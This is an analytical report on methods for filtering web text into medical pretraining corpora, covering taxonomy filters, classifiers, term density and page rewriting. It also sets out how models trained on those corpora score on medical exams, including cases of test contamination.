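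Builders have good reason to set a high threshold for the correctness label in medicine, but the label does not check facts at any threshold. An inaccurate page written like a textbook is more likely to pass than an accurate page written in plain language.

### Six invented pages

The pages below are invented, and their labels are plausible guesses. In each row, the first code is the main subject code and the first document type is the version 1 type.

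| Page | Subject codes | Document types | Reasoning | Correctness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal abstract on a gene linked to asthma | 616.2, 576 | Academic/Research, Academic Writing | Advanced | Highly Correct | Kept |
| Hospital page about endometriosis | 618.1, 616 | Reference, Knowledge Article | Basic | Highly Correct | Kept |
| Hospital leaflet on using an inhaler | 616.2, 615 | Reference, Tutorial | Basic | Highly Correct | Rejected |
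| Patient forum thread on stopping an antidepressant | 616.8, 615 | Social/Forum, Q&A Forum | Basic | Partially Correct | Rejected |
| Supplement seller's article on turmeric for arthritis | 615.5, 613.2 | Reference, Knowledge Article | Basic | Highly Correct | Kept |
| News report on a measles outbreak | 614.5, 616.9 | News/Editorial, News Article | Basic | Mostly Correct | Rejected |

The rule was designed to select pages like the abstract. It would also accept both the old and new versions of the endometriosis page, because they would get the same labels and the rule has no condition on dates. If the labelling model gave them only the code 618.1, the rule would reject both.

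The inhaler leaflet fails only because it is a tutorial. The forum thread fails on both its version 1 document type and its correctness. That is reasonable for most threads about stopping medication, but the rule would also reject a thread in which a pharmacist corrects dangerous advice.

The turmeric article is the most worrying case. Its author writes in the tone of an encyclopaedia, explains how a compound in turmeric might reduce inflammation, and links to the shop at the bottom. A labelling model could fairly label the page as a knowledge article first and promotion second, and the rule ignores the second label. Real pages from supplement sellers got into the finished dataset.

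### Why the brackets matter

Algorithm 6 mixes "and" with "or", so its effect depends on how the conditions are grouped. Let M mean that the main code is medical and the second is permitted, S that the second code is medical and the main one is permitted, and Q that the page meets every condition on type, reasoning and correctness. The two possible readings are:

(M or S) and Q

M or (S and Q)

Programming languages such as Python evaluate "and" before "or", so without brackets around the subject conditions, a computer would follow the second reading. Any page with a medical main code and a permitted second code would then pass with no further check. The inhaler leaflet, the forum thread and the measles report in the table above would all pass, and so would an advertisement with two medical codes. But a page with biology as its main subject and medicine as its second would have to meet every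 condition, which makes no sense as a design.

The first reading is almost certainly the intended one. Comments in the rule mark the subject pair, the document types and the quality conditions as separate steps. The company also describes the finished dataset, *Taxonomy Med w/ DCLM*, as targeting medical content that exhibits reasoning and is technically correct, which would not be true under the second reading. The dataset's size is weaker evidence. The rule keeps 1.0% of pages, while health made up 6.5% of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and a filter that let most medical pages through would probably keep more. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the collections and the definitions of the subject differ.

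The allowed document types need their own brackets too, because the rule joins the two lists with "or". If those brackets close too late, a page with the main type "Academic/Research" or "Reference" passes without any check on its reasoning or correctness. This mistake would admit the inhaler leaflet but still exclude the forum thread.

Every page in the dataset comes with its labels, so users can test the grouping. If the filter ran as intended, no page should have "News Article" or "Tutorial" as its main version 2 document type.

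### The added quality score

The pages that pass Algorithm 6 contain 433 billion tokens. Algorithm 7 also requires a minimum quality score from a classifier that the DCLM project trained for its general web dataset, DCLM-baseline. The classifier learned to recognise text like its good examples, which came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely synthetic instructions and answers for training AI assistants, and "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where members of the public explain difficult things in simple terms.

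The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast method. It gives each word, and optionally each short sequence of words, a list of numbers called a vector, and takes the average of all the vectors on the page, v̄. With two classes, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · v̄))

where w is a set of weights from training. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rises when the page has more of the vocabulary and phrasing of the good examples. On a page of 1,500 words, one wrong dose changes a single word and the few sequences around it, so the average and the score barely move. Nor do the good examples represent sound medicine in particular, since a forum member can explain a false idea about vaccines very clearly.

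Essential AI set the threshold at 0.01811, the value DCLM used to keep the top 10% of its cleaned pages. The value can be very low on a scale from 0 to 1 because DCLM chose it by rank. About 35% of the pages in the medical set exceed it, so the set was already much richer in explanatory text than DCLM's pool. The comparison is approximate because the two sets were cleaned differently.

| Set | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
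|---|---|---|---|
| All of Essential-Web | 23.6 billion | 24 trillion | 1,020 |
| After the medical rule | 235 million | 433 billion | 1,840 |
| After the quality score as well | 81.2 million | 205 billion | 2,520 |
| Removed by the quality score | 154 million | 228 billion | 1,480 |

Filtering by the score removes nearly two-thirds of the pages but only about half of the tokens, so the removed pages are shorter on average. Even the smaller set is about 20 times the size that Felipe and colleagues estimated for PubMed.

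The company's test models scored higher on all five medical tests after training on the smaller set than on the larger one, though some of the gains were slight. The company released only the smaller set as a ready-made dataset, so anyone who wants the larger one has to run Algorithm 6 on Essential-Web.

The classifier's score favours text that explains things, which partly offsets the pull towards research. But it can't restore text that the first rule rejected, such as the inhaler leaflet, even though the leaflet might score very well for its clear instructions.

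### Looser rules for medicine in the science filter

Essential AI also made a filter for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), with separate document types for medical pages. Its conditions for medicine are looser in most respects.

| | Medical filter | Medical pages in the STEM filter |
|---|---|---|
| Partner for code 61 | 50, 51, 54, 57, 58, 59 or 61 | Any code from 50 to 59, or 60, 61, 62, 66 or 00 (computing) |
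| Document types | One allowed type in either scheme, and no barred type | An allowed type in both schemes |
| Tutorials and news articles (version 2) | Barred | Allowed |
| Q&A forums (version 2) | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Reasoning depth | Basic or higher | Any definite grade, including "No Reasoning" |
| Technical correctness | Highly Correct or higher | No condition |

The inhaler leaflet passes this filter, and so do pages of a suitable type on radiotherapy and insulin pumps. A plain drug reference entry can also pass if its types are "Reference" and "Documentation". The measles report still fails because its version 1 type is news, and the filter requires an allowed type in both schemes. Pages that combine medicine with law, ethics or psychology also fail, as do pages with a single subject code.

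However, the STEM filter admits some medical pages that the labelling model has marked as wrong. For example, a reference article can pass with the label "Technically Flawed", which means it has significant errors that undermine its content. The paper describes the STEM dataset as documents that exhibit reasoning, but the printed rule removes only pages whose reasoning depth is missing or indeterminate. Pages about both medicine and engineering can also qualify under the engineering list instead, which allows personal pages in version 1 and audio transcripts in version 2. An insulin pump user's own account of adjusting the device could therefore pass.

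The STEM filter keeps about 1 billion pages and 1.74 trillion tokens. Adding the DCLM score reduces this to 342 million pages and 912 billion tokens. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* does not give the medical share of either set.

For patient care, the most useful combination of the two filters would probably accept pages with only one subject code, take the wider subject codes and the tutorials from the STEM filter, and keep the medical filter's correctness condition and its ban on advertising. It would recover many practical leaflets, but the turmeric article would still pass.

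## Medical classifiers, quality scores and term counts as other ways to select pages

A taxonomy filter works only on a crawl that someone has already labelled. Dataset builders without such labels, including most who work in languages other than English, have to train or borrow software that recognises medical pages. Their methods differ mainly in what they use as the standard for medical text: journal abstracts, a language model's yes-or-no judgments, exam questions, or a list of medical terms.

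### Word frequencies

The method that requires the least computation uses only the words a page contains. Felipe and colleagues used it in 2025 to extract TheBlueScrubs-v1 from SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens from Common Crawl, C4, Wikipedia, books and a few other sources. They began with 60,000 example texts, half medical. The medical texts came from PubMed abstracts, four collections of medical questions or dialogues, and encyclopaedia entries on medical terms. The rest came from book descriptions, news, Wikipedia, general web text and programming notebooks.

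The software converts each text into a list of word weights with a formula known as TF-IDF. In its basic form, the weight of a word w is

x(w) = (uses of w in the text) × log(N / n(w))

where N is the number of texts and n(w) is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in one text in a thousand gets 6.9 per use. Logistic regression then combines the weights into a probability that the text is medical:

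p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ β(w) x(w))))

Training sets the constant b and a coefficient β for each word. "Placebo" should get a positive coefficient and "paperback" a negative one.

The classifier processed all of SlimPajama in under 24 hours on eight GPUs. The researchers estimated that a larger neural classifier, Med-BERT, would need about nine days, and it did no better in their tests. After looking through pages at different scores, they set the threshold at 0.8 because many pages scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 were poor, ambiguous or only loosely medical. This left 25.1 billion tokens in 11.5 million documents, or 4% of SlimPajama. About 96% of those tokens come from Common Crawl and C4.

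The method doesn't filter by document type, so it keeps patient forums and practical advice that Essential AI's medical filter rejects. It would probably keep the inhaler leaflet, but also the turmeric article, which uses plenty of medical words. The results also depend on the choice of examples. Felipe and colleagues counted all news as non-medical, even a report on a measles outbreak, and none of their six medical sources consists of ordinary clinic pages.

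Their label for cancer is looser still. They trained a second classifier to separate texts with at least one word from a list that includes "tumor", "malignant" and "chemotherapy" from texts with none. It marks 29% of the documents as cancer-related, and these hold 47% of the tokens. Long documents are more likely to mention cancer at least once, so many of the long documents it marks are probably about something else.

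### Why precision falls on a real crawl

Precision is the share of pages kept by a filter that belong. On an outside test set, Felipe and colleagues measured a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.85. They had not audited the labels in that set, and they do not give the threshold they used.

A more general problem is that precision depends on how common medical pages are in the collection:

precision = r m / (r m + f (1 − m))

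Here r is recall, m is the share of pages that are medical, and f is the share of non-medical pages that the filter wrongly keeps. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the outside test set was medical and that f was about 0.16%. In a crawl where one page in 20 is medical, the same classifier would have a precision of about 97%. On the researchers' own test set, where half the texts were medical, f was about 1.6%, which would lower precision on the crawl to about 76%.

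A threshold of 0.8 should do better than one of 0.5, so 76% may be too low. Still, precision measured on a test set with many medical pages is a poor guide to the finished corpus. A builder would learn more by having someone read a few hundred randomly chosen pages that the filter kept.

### Scores from token probabilities

Felipe and colleagues next had Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, grade every document in the corpus from 1 to 5 for medical relevance, for precision and factual detail, and for safety and ethical standards. At first the model answered in free text, and the script that searched each answer for a number failed about 20% of the time.

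The researchers therefore made the model answer with a number and recorded the probability it gave to each of the five possible grades. After scaling these probabilities to add up to 1, they took the average grade:

score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

If the model gives 70% to grade 5, 25% to grade 4 and 5% to grade 3, the score is the weighted average, 4.65. This method always produces a score and uses more information than the top grade alone. But a document scores 3.0 both when the model gives 100% to grade 3 and when it gives 50% each to grades 1 and 5. The second case is much more worrying for safety, and the dataset contains only the average, so its users can't tell the two cases apart.

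Scoring took 27 days on eight GPUs, or about 5,200 GPU-hours. That is roughly 700 times as much compute per token as the word-frequency filter uses, so the filter has to run first. The model could also process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, while the average book in the corpus has about 230,000.

Llama's scores are high, with 78% of the texts getting 5.0 for relevance, 68% for factual precision and 62% for safety. Three clinicians rated 60 of the texts for relevance and safety. They did not rate factual precision, because people find it hard to judge consistently without reference material, which Llama also lacked.

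### A small classifier trained by a large model

Builders can also let a language model choose the examples. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) describe building a German corpus, FineMed-de, from FineWeb2, a multilingual collection of cleaned Common Crawl text. They gave Mistral's open model Mixtral about 260,000 German pages and asked for a "yes" or "no" on each.

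To get a "yes" from the model, a page had to be about health or medicine and also "scientific, high-quality, accurate, and well-structured". The instructions excluded news and similar writing by people without medical expertise. Because a single "yes" covers subject, form and apparent correctness, nobody can separate the three later, which Essential AI's labels allow.

Three people checked 100 pages, half of which Mixtral had accepted. Doll and colleagues do not describe the three as clinicians. Mixtral's precision was 92% and its recall 90%, measured against their judgement. All three rejected a page Mixtral had accepted that began with a link to a mango chicken curry recipe and went on to praise the vitamins in tiger nuts. Two rejected a listing for an orthopaedic surgeon in Cologne.

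The researchers then trained a classifier with 279 million parameters to copy Mixtral's answers. They cared more about keeping bad pages out than about finding every good one, so they decided when to stop training with a measure that favours precision (P) over recall (R):

F = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R), with β = 0.7

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.8, so it missed one in five of the pages that Mixtral would have accepted. Running it on all 428 million German pages took about 400 GPU-hours, and it kept 7.3 million pages with 5.1 billion words.

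Those 7.3 million pages are only 1.7% of the crawl, although Mixtral had accepted 19% of the labelled sample. The sample was evidently not typical of the crawl, so it is doubtful that the precision of 0.95 holds for the whole crawl. On the test pages, the classifier wrongly accepted about 1% of the pages that Mixtral had rejected. If it did the same across the crawl, wrongly accepted pages would make up about half of the corpus or more. The real share may be much smaller, because a sample with more health content probably also has more borderline pages, which are the easiest to misclassify. Doll and colleagues do not report a check of the finished corpus that would show the real share.

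van Es (2026), in *Language corpora for the Dutch medical domain*, used a similar method with less checking. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, labelled 100,000 random web texts as medical or not. Van Es then trained a single added layer on top of an existing Dutch language model, whose own parameters stayed fixed, and ran the result on Dutch web pages and PDF files. It found 13.7 billion words of medical text, but van Es gives no precision or recall. Most of the other 21 billion words in the Dutch corpus are machine translations, chiefly of English papers and hospital records, and van Es warns that their quality may not match the originals.

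### Similarity to exam questions

Rahman and colleagues needed no labelled pages for their corpus, MedFineWeb. They took about 50,000 questions and answers from MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA as a picture of what medical text looks like. An embedding model turned each question, and each of 2 million web passages of about 1,000 words, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software scored a passage by its average similarity to the five closest questions:

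s(c) = ⅕ Σ cos(c, rᵢ), for the five nearest questions r₁ to r₅

It did this separately for each of the three question sets, and each time kept the top half of the passages.

Always keeping the top-ranked half of the passages is a serious weakness. The passages came from general web text, and perhaps 6.5% of that is about health, going by WebOrganizer's figure. Even if every health passage ranked in the top half, about 87% of each selection would be about something else. Setting a threshold on the similarity score, or keeping a much smaller fraction, would have been better.

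The reported size is also impossible. Rahman and colleagues write that the three selections of 1 million passages barely overlap and together make 3 million, but they drew all three from the same 2 million passages. They also report that a check for text shared with the exams flagged 22 passages, or about 0.0018% of the total, which suggests a total of about 1.2 million. The three selections would then overlap heavily, as expected if they all favour the same medical and scientific passages. MedFineWeb is a useful example of a method that needs few resources, but the description of the corpus needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

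### A general health label, then finer scores

Builders of general web corpora usually treat health as one of about two dozen topics, as WebOrganizer does. A multilingual classifier from NVIDIA has 26 topics, with separate labels for food, pets, science, and beauty and fitness, so its "Health" label is probably narrower than WebOrganizer's.

Huang and colleagues at Doctolib, a French medical booking company, built a French corpus called FineMed, which is separate from the German project. They first ran NVIDIA's classifier and kept the documents whose most likely label was "Health".

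| French source | Documents | Labelled "Health" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-2 (web pages) | 360 million | 18.9 million | 5.3% |
| FinePDFs (PDF files from the web) | 27.3 million | 2.1 million | 7.7% |
| FineWiki (Wikipedia) | 2.57 million | 38,600 | 1.5% |

The French filter kept 5.3% of the web pages and the German one 1.7%, although both started from the same multilingual collection. Much of the difference probably comes from their criteria, since the French filter selected pages about health in general and the German one only pages about scientific medicine. The French classifier also processes only the first 512 tokens of a document, so it could easily label a treatment guideline "Law & Government", the most common label among the PDF files, if the guideline opens with several pages about the ministry responsible for it.

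Selecting pages by a health label alone lets in many commercial ones. Huang and colleagues trained a second classifier to sort the health pages into 15 kinds. Of those from FineWeb-2, 14.5% were commercial or promotional, 7.4% were about wellness, supplements and alternative medicine, and only 3.3% were clinical guidelines. The small classifier learned from labels produced by a large Qwen model, and it found 74% of the pages that Qwen had labelled commercial and 54% of those it had labelled guidelines.

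Another small model scores each document from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The scale adds one point each, in order, for basic health information, usable content with little noise, precise terminology, clear structure, and expert synthesis or practical guidance. Under the instructions, the second point is for consistency and tone, "without assessing external truth", and the fifth is for organisation, on the same basis.

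Labelling with the Qwen models and running the small models on all 21.1 million documents took about 490 GPU-hours, including computing the medical-term measure described below. The researchers released the whole corpus with its labels, so others can choose their own thresholds. Huang and colleagues are preparing a multilingual version.

### Counting medical terms

Term counts were in use before the language models that now do most of the labelling. *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (2024) describes a filter that sets one threshold for the number of different medical keywords in a text and another for the share of the text's length that those keywords take up. The first should exclude an advertisement that repeats "diabetes" 20 times, and the second should exclude a long novel in which several characters fall ill.

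Huang and colleagues use only the second measure, but replace the fixed list with a model that finds medical terms in context:

density = characters in medical terms / all characters

The model recognises diseases and symptoms, drugs, body parts, procedures, molecules such as genes and proteins, devices, vital signs, and organisms such as bacteria. The two medical terms in "Amoxicillin treats pneumonia." take up 20 of its 29 characters, so the density is 0.69. To save time, the software measures only the middle 512 tokens of a long document.

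The researchers wanted dense text because they were training encoders, models that label and sort text but don't write it. An encoder learns by guessing hidden words, and it learns little medicine if most of those words are ordinary French. In their tests, filtering by density worked better than filtering by educational quality, and combining the two worked best. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the same holds for models that write answers.

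Term density is a poor measure of usefulness to patients. "If your child gets worse, go to the emergency room tonight" has a density of zero, because the instructions for finding terms exclude people, places and lengths of time. They also exclude numbers, including doses. The turmeric article would score high because it mentions compounds, joints and inflammation.

The final French filter requires a density of at least 0.1 and an educational score of at least 4. It keeps 2.1 million of the 21.1 million documents and 3.8 billion of the 19.2 billion words.

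### Rewriting pages that a filter would reject

A filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if one good paragraph sits among menus and advertisements. Huang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite pages so that more of each one was medical. The work has two steps:

1. The model decides whether the page has enough medical content to rewrite. If so, it proposes several combinations of genre and reader, such as a drug information sheet for pharmacists, and the software picks one at random.
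2. The model rewrites the page in that form. Its instructions are to keep every medical fact, remove everything else and invent nothing.

The first step is another filter. In a trial on a million pages, the model rejected 27.5%. To save computing time on the full corpus, the researchers first dropped pages with an educational score of 0 or a density below 0.01. The rewritten corpus has 13.6 million documents and 4.5 billion words, with about twice the original's average density. Rewriting took about 4,900 GPU-hours, ten times as many as the labelling.

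The model sometimes invented facts despite being instructed not to. Huang and colleagues had another language model compare 501 rewritten documents with their originals. It flagged 9.0% of the rewrites for invented facts, 3.6% for changed clinical relationships and 1.6% for altered negations. The researchers read every case flagged for invented facts and confirmed most of them. Some rewrites turned a cautious statement into a confident one, and one reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. If 9% held for the whole corpus, about 1.2 million documents would contain invented facts, but this is a rough estimate because the sample took equal numbers from web pages, PDF files and Wikipedia.

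One example from Huang and colleagues is worse than the error rates suggest. A person with asthma-like chronic bronchitis writes to the website of a company that sells essential oils and asks whether one oil can replace another in its bronchitis blend. An employee replies that this seems quite possible and suggests 30 drops. The rewritten version is a pharmacist's information sheet with Latin plant names, a section on pharmacological properties and a "validated" change of dose. Huang and colleagues present it as adding no clinical facts, but nobody had validated the change, and the new format makes an employee's casual reply read like professional guidance.

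The instructions make this kind of result more likely because they require the model to remove prices, retailers' names and legal disclaimers, which are some of the best clues that a page is selling something. A filter for document type would probably reject the original thread as a forum, but it could easily accept the rewritten sheet. Anyone who uses rewriting should therefore filter by document type and source first, and keep a link from each new text to its original.

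### Licensed books and papers

The corpus behind *MedXIAOHE*, ByteDance's medical model, depends much less on the web. Licensed medical books and papers, many of them scanned, supply nearly as many of its 640 billion tokens as the public web does. Images of visible disease, such as skin lesions, account for 28 billion and open datasets for 22 billion. ByteDance ranks the smaller sources higher in quality, with web data last.

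The company still needed a filter, so it trained a fastText classifier, the same simple type that DCLM uses, in repeated rounds. In each round, the classifier sorted a sample into high and low quality, a stronger language model checked the results, and the checked examples went into the next round of training. This continued until the classifier reached a target accuracy, which the report on the model does not give.

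More unusually, the project checks for missing subjects. ByteDance used language models to extract 1.4 million medical terms from its literature and arrange them in a five-level tree. Software can then scan the corpus for these terms in about 20 hours and find diseases that hardly appear, so the company knows what to collect next. None of the web filters above does this, so they can discard nearly every page on a rare disease without anyone noticing.

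To compare the tree with other collections of terms, the company used the average similarity of each term in a set A to its closest match in a set B:

C(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(a, b)

The sum runs over every term a in A, and the maximum over every term b in B. For terms from medical pages in Common Crawl, the result was 0.95 when measured against the tree. In the other direction it was 0.89, so the tree has terms without a close match in the web pages. Two related but different diseases can also get a high similarity, so the second figure does not mean that the web covers 89% of medicine. The measure also compares only names, so it cannot detect when a page mentions a rare disease but is wrong about how to treat it.

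In *MedXIAOHE*, licensed physicians labelled images and a panel of senior experts corrected their work, but the paper describes only automatic quality checks for text. Purchased books and papers have an advantage over web text because editors and reviewers have worked on them, though old textbooks also go out of date.

### The methods compared

The last column covers only checks of text or its labels.

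| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss or let in | Clinicians involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy filter (Essential-Web) | A crawl that already has labels | Misses practical leaflets and pages with one subject code; lets in promotion written as reference | None reported |
| Word frequencies and model scores (TheBlueScrubs) | 60,000 example texts; about 5,200 GPU-hours for the scores | Misses health news; lets in promotion with medical vocabulary | Three, for 60 texts; none rated factual precision |
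| Small classifier trained by a large model (German and Dutch corpora) | 100,000 to 260,000 pages labelled by a model | The German version misses a fifth of the pages its teacher would accept; both copy the teacher's mistakes | None reported |
| Similarity to exam questions (MedFineWeb) | Exam questions and an embedding model | Lets in mostly non-medical text, because it keeps half of everything | None reported |
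| Health label, educational score and term density (French corpus) | A general topic classifier and three small models | Misses plain advice for patients; lets in dense, tidy pages about supplements | None reported |
| Rewriting (French corpus) | About 4,900 GPU-hours | Adds invented facts; removes signs that a page is selling something | None reported |
| Licensed text with a term tree (MedXIAOHE) | Licences, scanning and a large engineering team | Finds missing subjects but not wrong advice | None reported for text; physicians labelled images |

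## How models trained on the filtered text score on medical exams

To test whether its medical filter improves a model, Essential AI trained copies of one small model on different text and gave each copy the same five medical tests. The model had 2.3 billion parameters and had already trained on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, a general web dataset. The researchers annealed one copy on more DCLM-baseline for comparison, and each of the others on 80 billion tokens from a single candidate set, with no general text mixed in. Before training, they removed text from all the sets if it shared a run of 13 words with the test questions.

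The table gives the percentage of correct answers with standard errors, as *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports them. The last column is the plain average of the five scores.

| Annealing text | CareQA | MedMCQA | MedQA-USMLE | PubMedQA | MMLU, medical part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web (DCLM-baseline) | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 31.6 ± 0.7 | 25.9 ± 1.2 | 70.6 ± 2.0 | 31.0 ± 1.5 | 37.2 |
| TheBlueScrubs | 25.1 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 0.7 | 25.3 ± 1.2 | 69.2 ± 2.1 | 25.7 ± 1.4 | 35.5 |
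| Taxonomy filter alone | 27.7 ± 0.6 | 32.5 ± 0.7 | 28.1 ± 1.3 | 67.0 ± 2.1 | 29.5 ± 1.5 | 37.0 |
| Taxonomy filter plus DCLM score | 31.5 ± 0.6 | 32.7 ± 0.7 | 30.1 ± 1.3 | 68.6 ± 2.1 | 39.2 ± 1.6 | 40.4 |

### Where the 8.6% comes from

Essential AI advertises its medical dataset as 8.6% better than the best existing one. This is a relative gain, as the average score rose 3.2 points, from 37.2% to 40.4%. Guessing would average 26.7% on these tests, and measured from there, the same 3.2 points are a gain of about 30%. The percentage therefore means little without the underlying scores.

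The "best existing" dataset in this comparison is DCLM-baseline, which is not medical. Models trained on TheBlueScrubs, the only public medical corpus drawn from Common Crawl that Essential AI knew of, scored lower than models trained on general web text.

Half of the gain comes from the medical part of MMLU, where the score rose by 8.2 points. CareQA rose by 4.6, MedQA-USMLE by 4.2 and MedMCQA by 1.1, while PubMedQA fell by 2.0. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the overall gain. This error doesn't include random variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one model per dataset.

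The taxonomy filter did nothing for the average by itself. But the general web text it competed against had already passed the DCLM quality score, so the comparison is a little unfair to the labels:

| | Without the DCLM score | With the DCLM score |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | Not tested | 37.2 |
| Medical text selected by labels | 37.0 | 40.4 |

Selecting medical pages adds 3.2 points among pages with a high quality score, and adding the quality score to a medical filter adds 3.5. Essential AI's science filter shows a similar pattern on the science and engineering part of MMLU. The model trained on general web text scored 27.7%, compared with 29.1% when the training text was selected by labels alone and 34.5% when it was selected by labels and the quality score.

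The quality score might help because explanatory pages teach more medicine. It might also help because its classifier learned mostly from instructions with answers, so the selected pages may resemble test questions more closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Many of the scores are close to the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions. On MedQA-USMLE, the models trained on general web text and on TheBlueScrubs both score within one standard error of 25%, and the model trained on TheBlueScrubs is also that close on CareQA and the medical part of MMLU. Even the best model got seven out of ten MedQA-USMLE questions wrong. A small model scoring this low may gain several points just by getting better at matching an answer to its letter. The results are useful for ranking datasets, but they aren't evidence that a model is fit to answer patients.

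TheBlueScrubs was at a disadvantage because it has only about 24 billion tokens by Essential AI's count, so the model went through it more than three times, while the other sets were large enough to supply 80 billion tokens without repeats. The repetition probably matters little, since Doll and colleagues cite earlier research in which overfitting became a concern only after about four passes. A more important difference may be that Essential AI evidently did not use each document's safety and accuracy scores to remove the weaker documents, since it lists the corpus at nearly its full size.

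### TheBlueScrubs on a larger model

Felipe and colleagues did use those scores when they tested their own corpus. They dropped documents with a safety score below 4 and, among the rest, favoured those with high medical relevance. They then continued training Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 2 billion tokens of this filtered text. They trained a second copy of the model on 2 billion tokens from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government collection of medical vocabularies.

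Across ten tests, the model trained on TheBlueScrubs averages 67.9%, the one trained on UMLS 64.3%, and the original Llama model, with no extra training, 67.5%. The researchers emphasise the lead over UMLS, but UMLS is a list of terms and their relationships, which makes it a weak comparison for ordinary prose. The lead over the original model is only 0.4 points. The TheBlueScrubs model scores higher than the original on professional medicine, biology and virology, and slightly lower on anatomy, clinical knowledge and MedQA.

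The paper also lists a version of each model marked "MMLU" but doesn't explain the mark. Of these, the version trained with no medical corpus averages 69.5% and the TheBlueScrubs version 69.4%. On separate questions about devices, disorders, drugs, genes and procedures, the UMLS version scores 88.4%, the TheBlueScrubs version 87.6% and the original model 86.8%. Training on two billion tokens of web text, even after filtering for safety, made almost no measurable difference to a model that already scored fairly well on medical questions.

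### German models and a useful control

The German results look much better at first. Doll and colleagues continued training three models for two passes over their German medical corpus. This training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so they then merged each trained model's parameters with the original's. They tested the models on a German version of three medical subjects from MMLU and on 500 machine-translated MedQA questions.

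| Model | Original | After training and merging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained on random German pages | 59.1 | 62.9 |

Few papers in this field include a comparison like the one in the last row. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, only 0.89% of which their classifier labelled as medical. This model gained 3.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the one trained on medical pages. More than half of the improvement seems to come from extra training on German, or from good general web text.

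The filtered-text model's remaining advantage of 2.3 points is about one standard error, and all of it comes from anatomy, which has only about 135 questions. The model trained on random pages did better on college medicine and slightly better on MedQA. Doll and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific corpus has a significant impact. The average score favors the filtered text, and the gap was 3.2 points before merging, but one training run of each kind is weak evidence for that conclusion.

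OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini also compared the models' free-text answers in pairs. The adapted Qwen model won 66% of its comparisons with the original and lost 33%. At 24 billion parameters, the original model won more often, even though the adapted one had the higher exam score.

A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then checked 216 answers from each model for specific faults. Invented facts and overconfidence became less common in the adapted 7-billion-parameter models. But the adapted Mistral model mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation. Its exam average had risen by nearly seven points, so a hospital that looked only at exam scores would not know that German patients would often get answers partly in another language.

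### French models that label text

Huang and colleagues were training encoders, so they tested them on seven French tasks instead of exams. The tasks include marking diseases and drugs in clinical text and assigning a patient case to a diagnostic category. They summarise the results partly by win probability, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against the others in the same experiment. Each model had 77 such comparisons in the filtering experiment.

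| Experiment | Training text | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | All health pages | 45.5% |
| Filtering | Educational score of at least 4 | 40.3% |
| Filtering | Medical-term density of at least 0.1 | 66.2% |
| Filtering | Both conditions | 68.8% |
| Rewriting | Original pages only | 54.0% |
| Rewriting | Rewritten pages only | 57.1% |
| Rewriting | Rewritten pages plus unfiltered originals | 65.1% |
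| Rewriting | Rewritten pages plus filtered originals | 77.8% |

Figures from the two experiments are not comparable because each experiment compared a different set of methods. Filtering by the educational score alone did worse than no filter on this measure but better on the researchers' other summary, which accounts for the size of each win, so its effect is uncertain. Rewriting alone helped only slightly with a million source pages, although it had seemed far more effective with 100,000. Results also depended heavily on the rewriting model. A general Qwen model gave the best results, while text rewritten by the medical model MedGemma did worse than the original pages.

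The finished encoder, DoctoBERT-fr, won 97% of its comparisons on the seven public tasks. On the researchers' own clinical task, which covers consultation summaries and patient-record entries, it scored 78.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while ModernCamemBERT, a general French encoder, scored 78.6. A second encoder that the researchers trained on the same corpus came first with 79.4, but all eleven models scored between 77.3 and 79.4. Scores on the public tasks therefore overstate how much the filtered corpus helps with the records a medical company handles.

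### When the test is in the training data

A small experiment by Marin, an open project that trains language models, shows how easily a medical score can mislead. Marin annealed a model on four passes over about 500 million tokens of medical questions and answers, as recorded in its log, *Medical Data Anneal*. The model's average score on six biology and medicine subjects from MMLU rose from 59.9% to 72.1%, and its score on professional medicine rose from 55% to 79%.

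The team suspected contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions. One of the collections shared many ten-word sequences with MMLU (an overlap score of about 0.2), and some of the matches were patient histories. After decontamination the average was 60.3%, so nearly all of the gain had disappeared. According to the log, scores were still very good in every subject except biology, which "crashed" for unknown reasons, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

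The annealed model was also not much better at predicting PubMed abstracts and papers. One explanation in the log is that the questions had taught it the style of the tests more than the medicine. Exam-style questions make up a smaller share of web pages than of question collections, but crawls still pick up exam-preparation sites. Removing 13-word matches, as Essential AI did, would catch copied questions but miss paraphrased ones.

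### Whether strong general models still gain

The language models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the gains shrink as the models improve. The German corpus raised the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models by more than six points and that of the 24-billion-parameter model by three. ByteDance's own report, *MedXIAOHE*, puts OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Thinking within two points of ByteDance's medical model on MedQA-USMLE. A developer who pretrains on trillions of tokens of web text has probably included many of the medical pages that a filter would select, which would explain this pattern.

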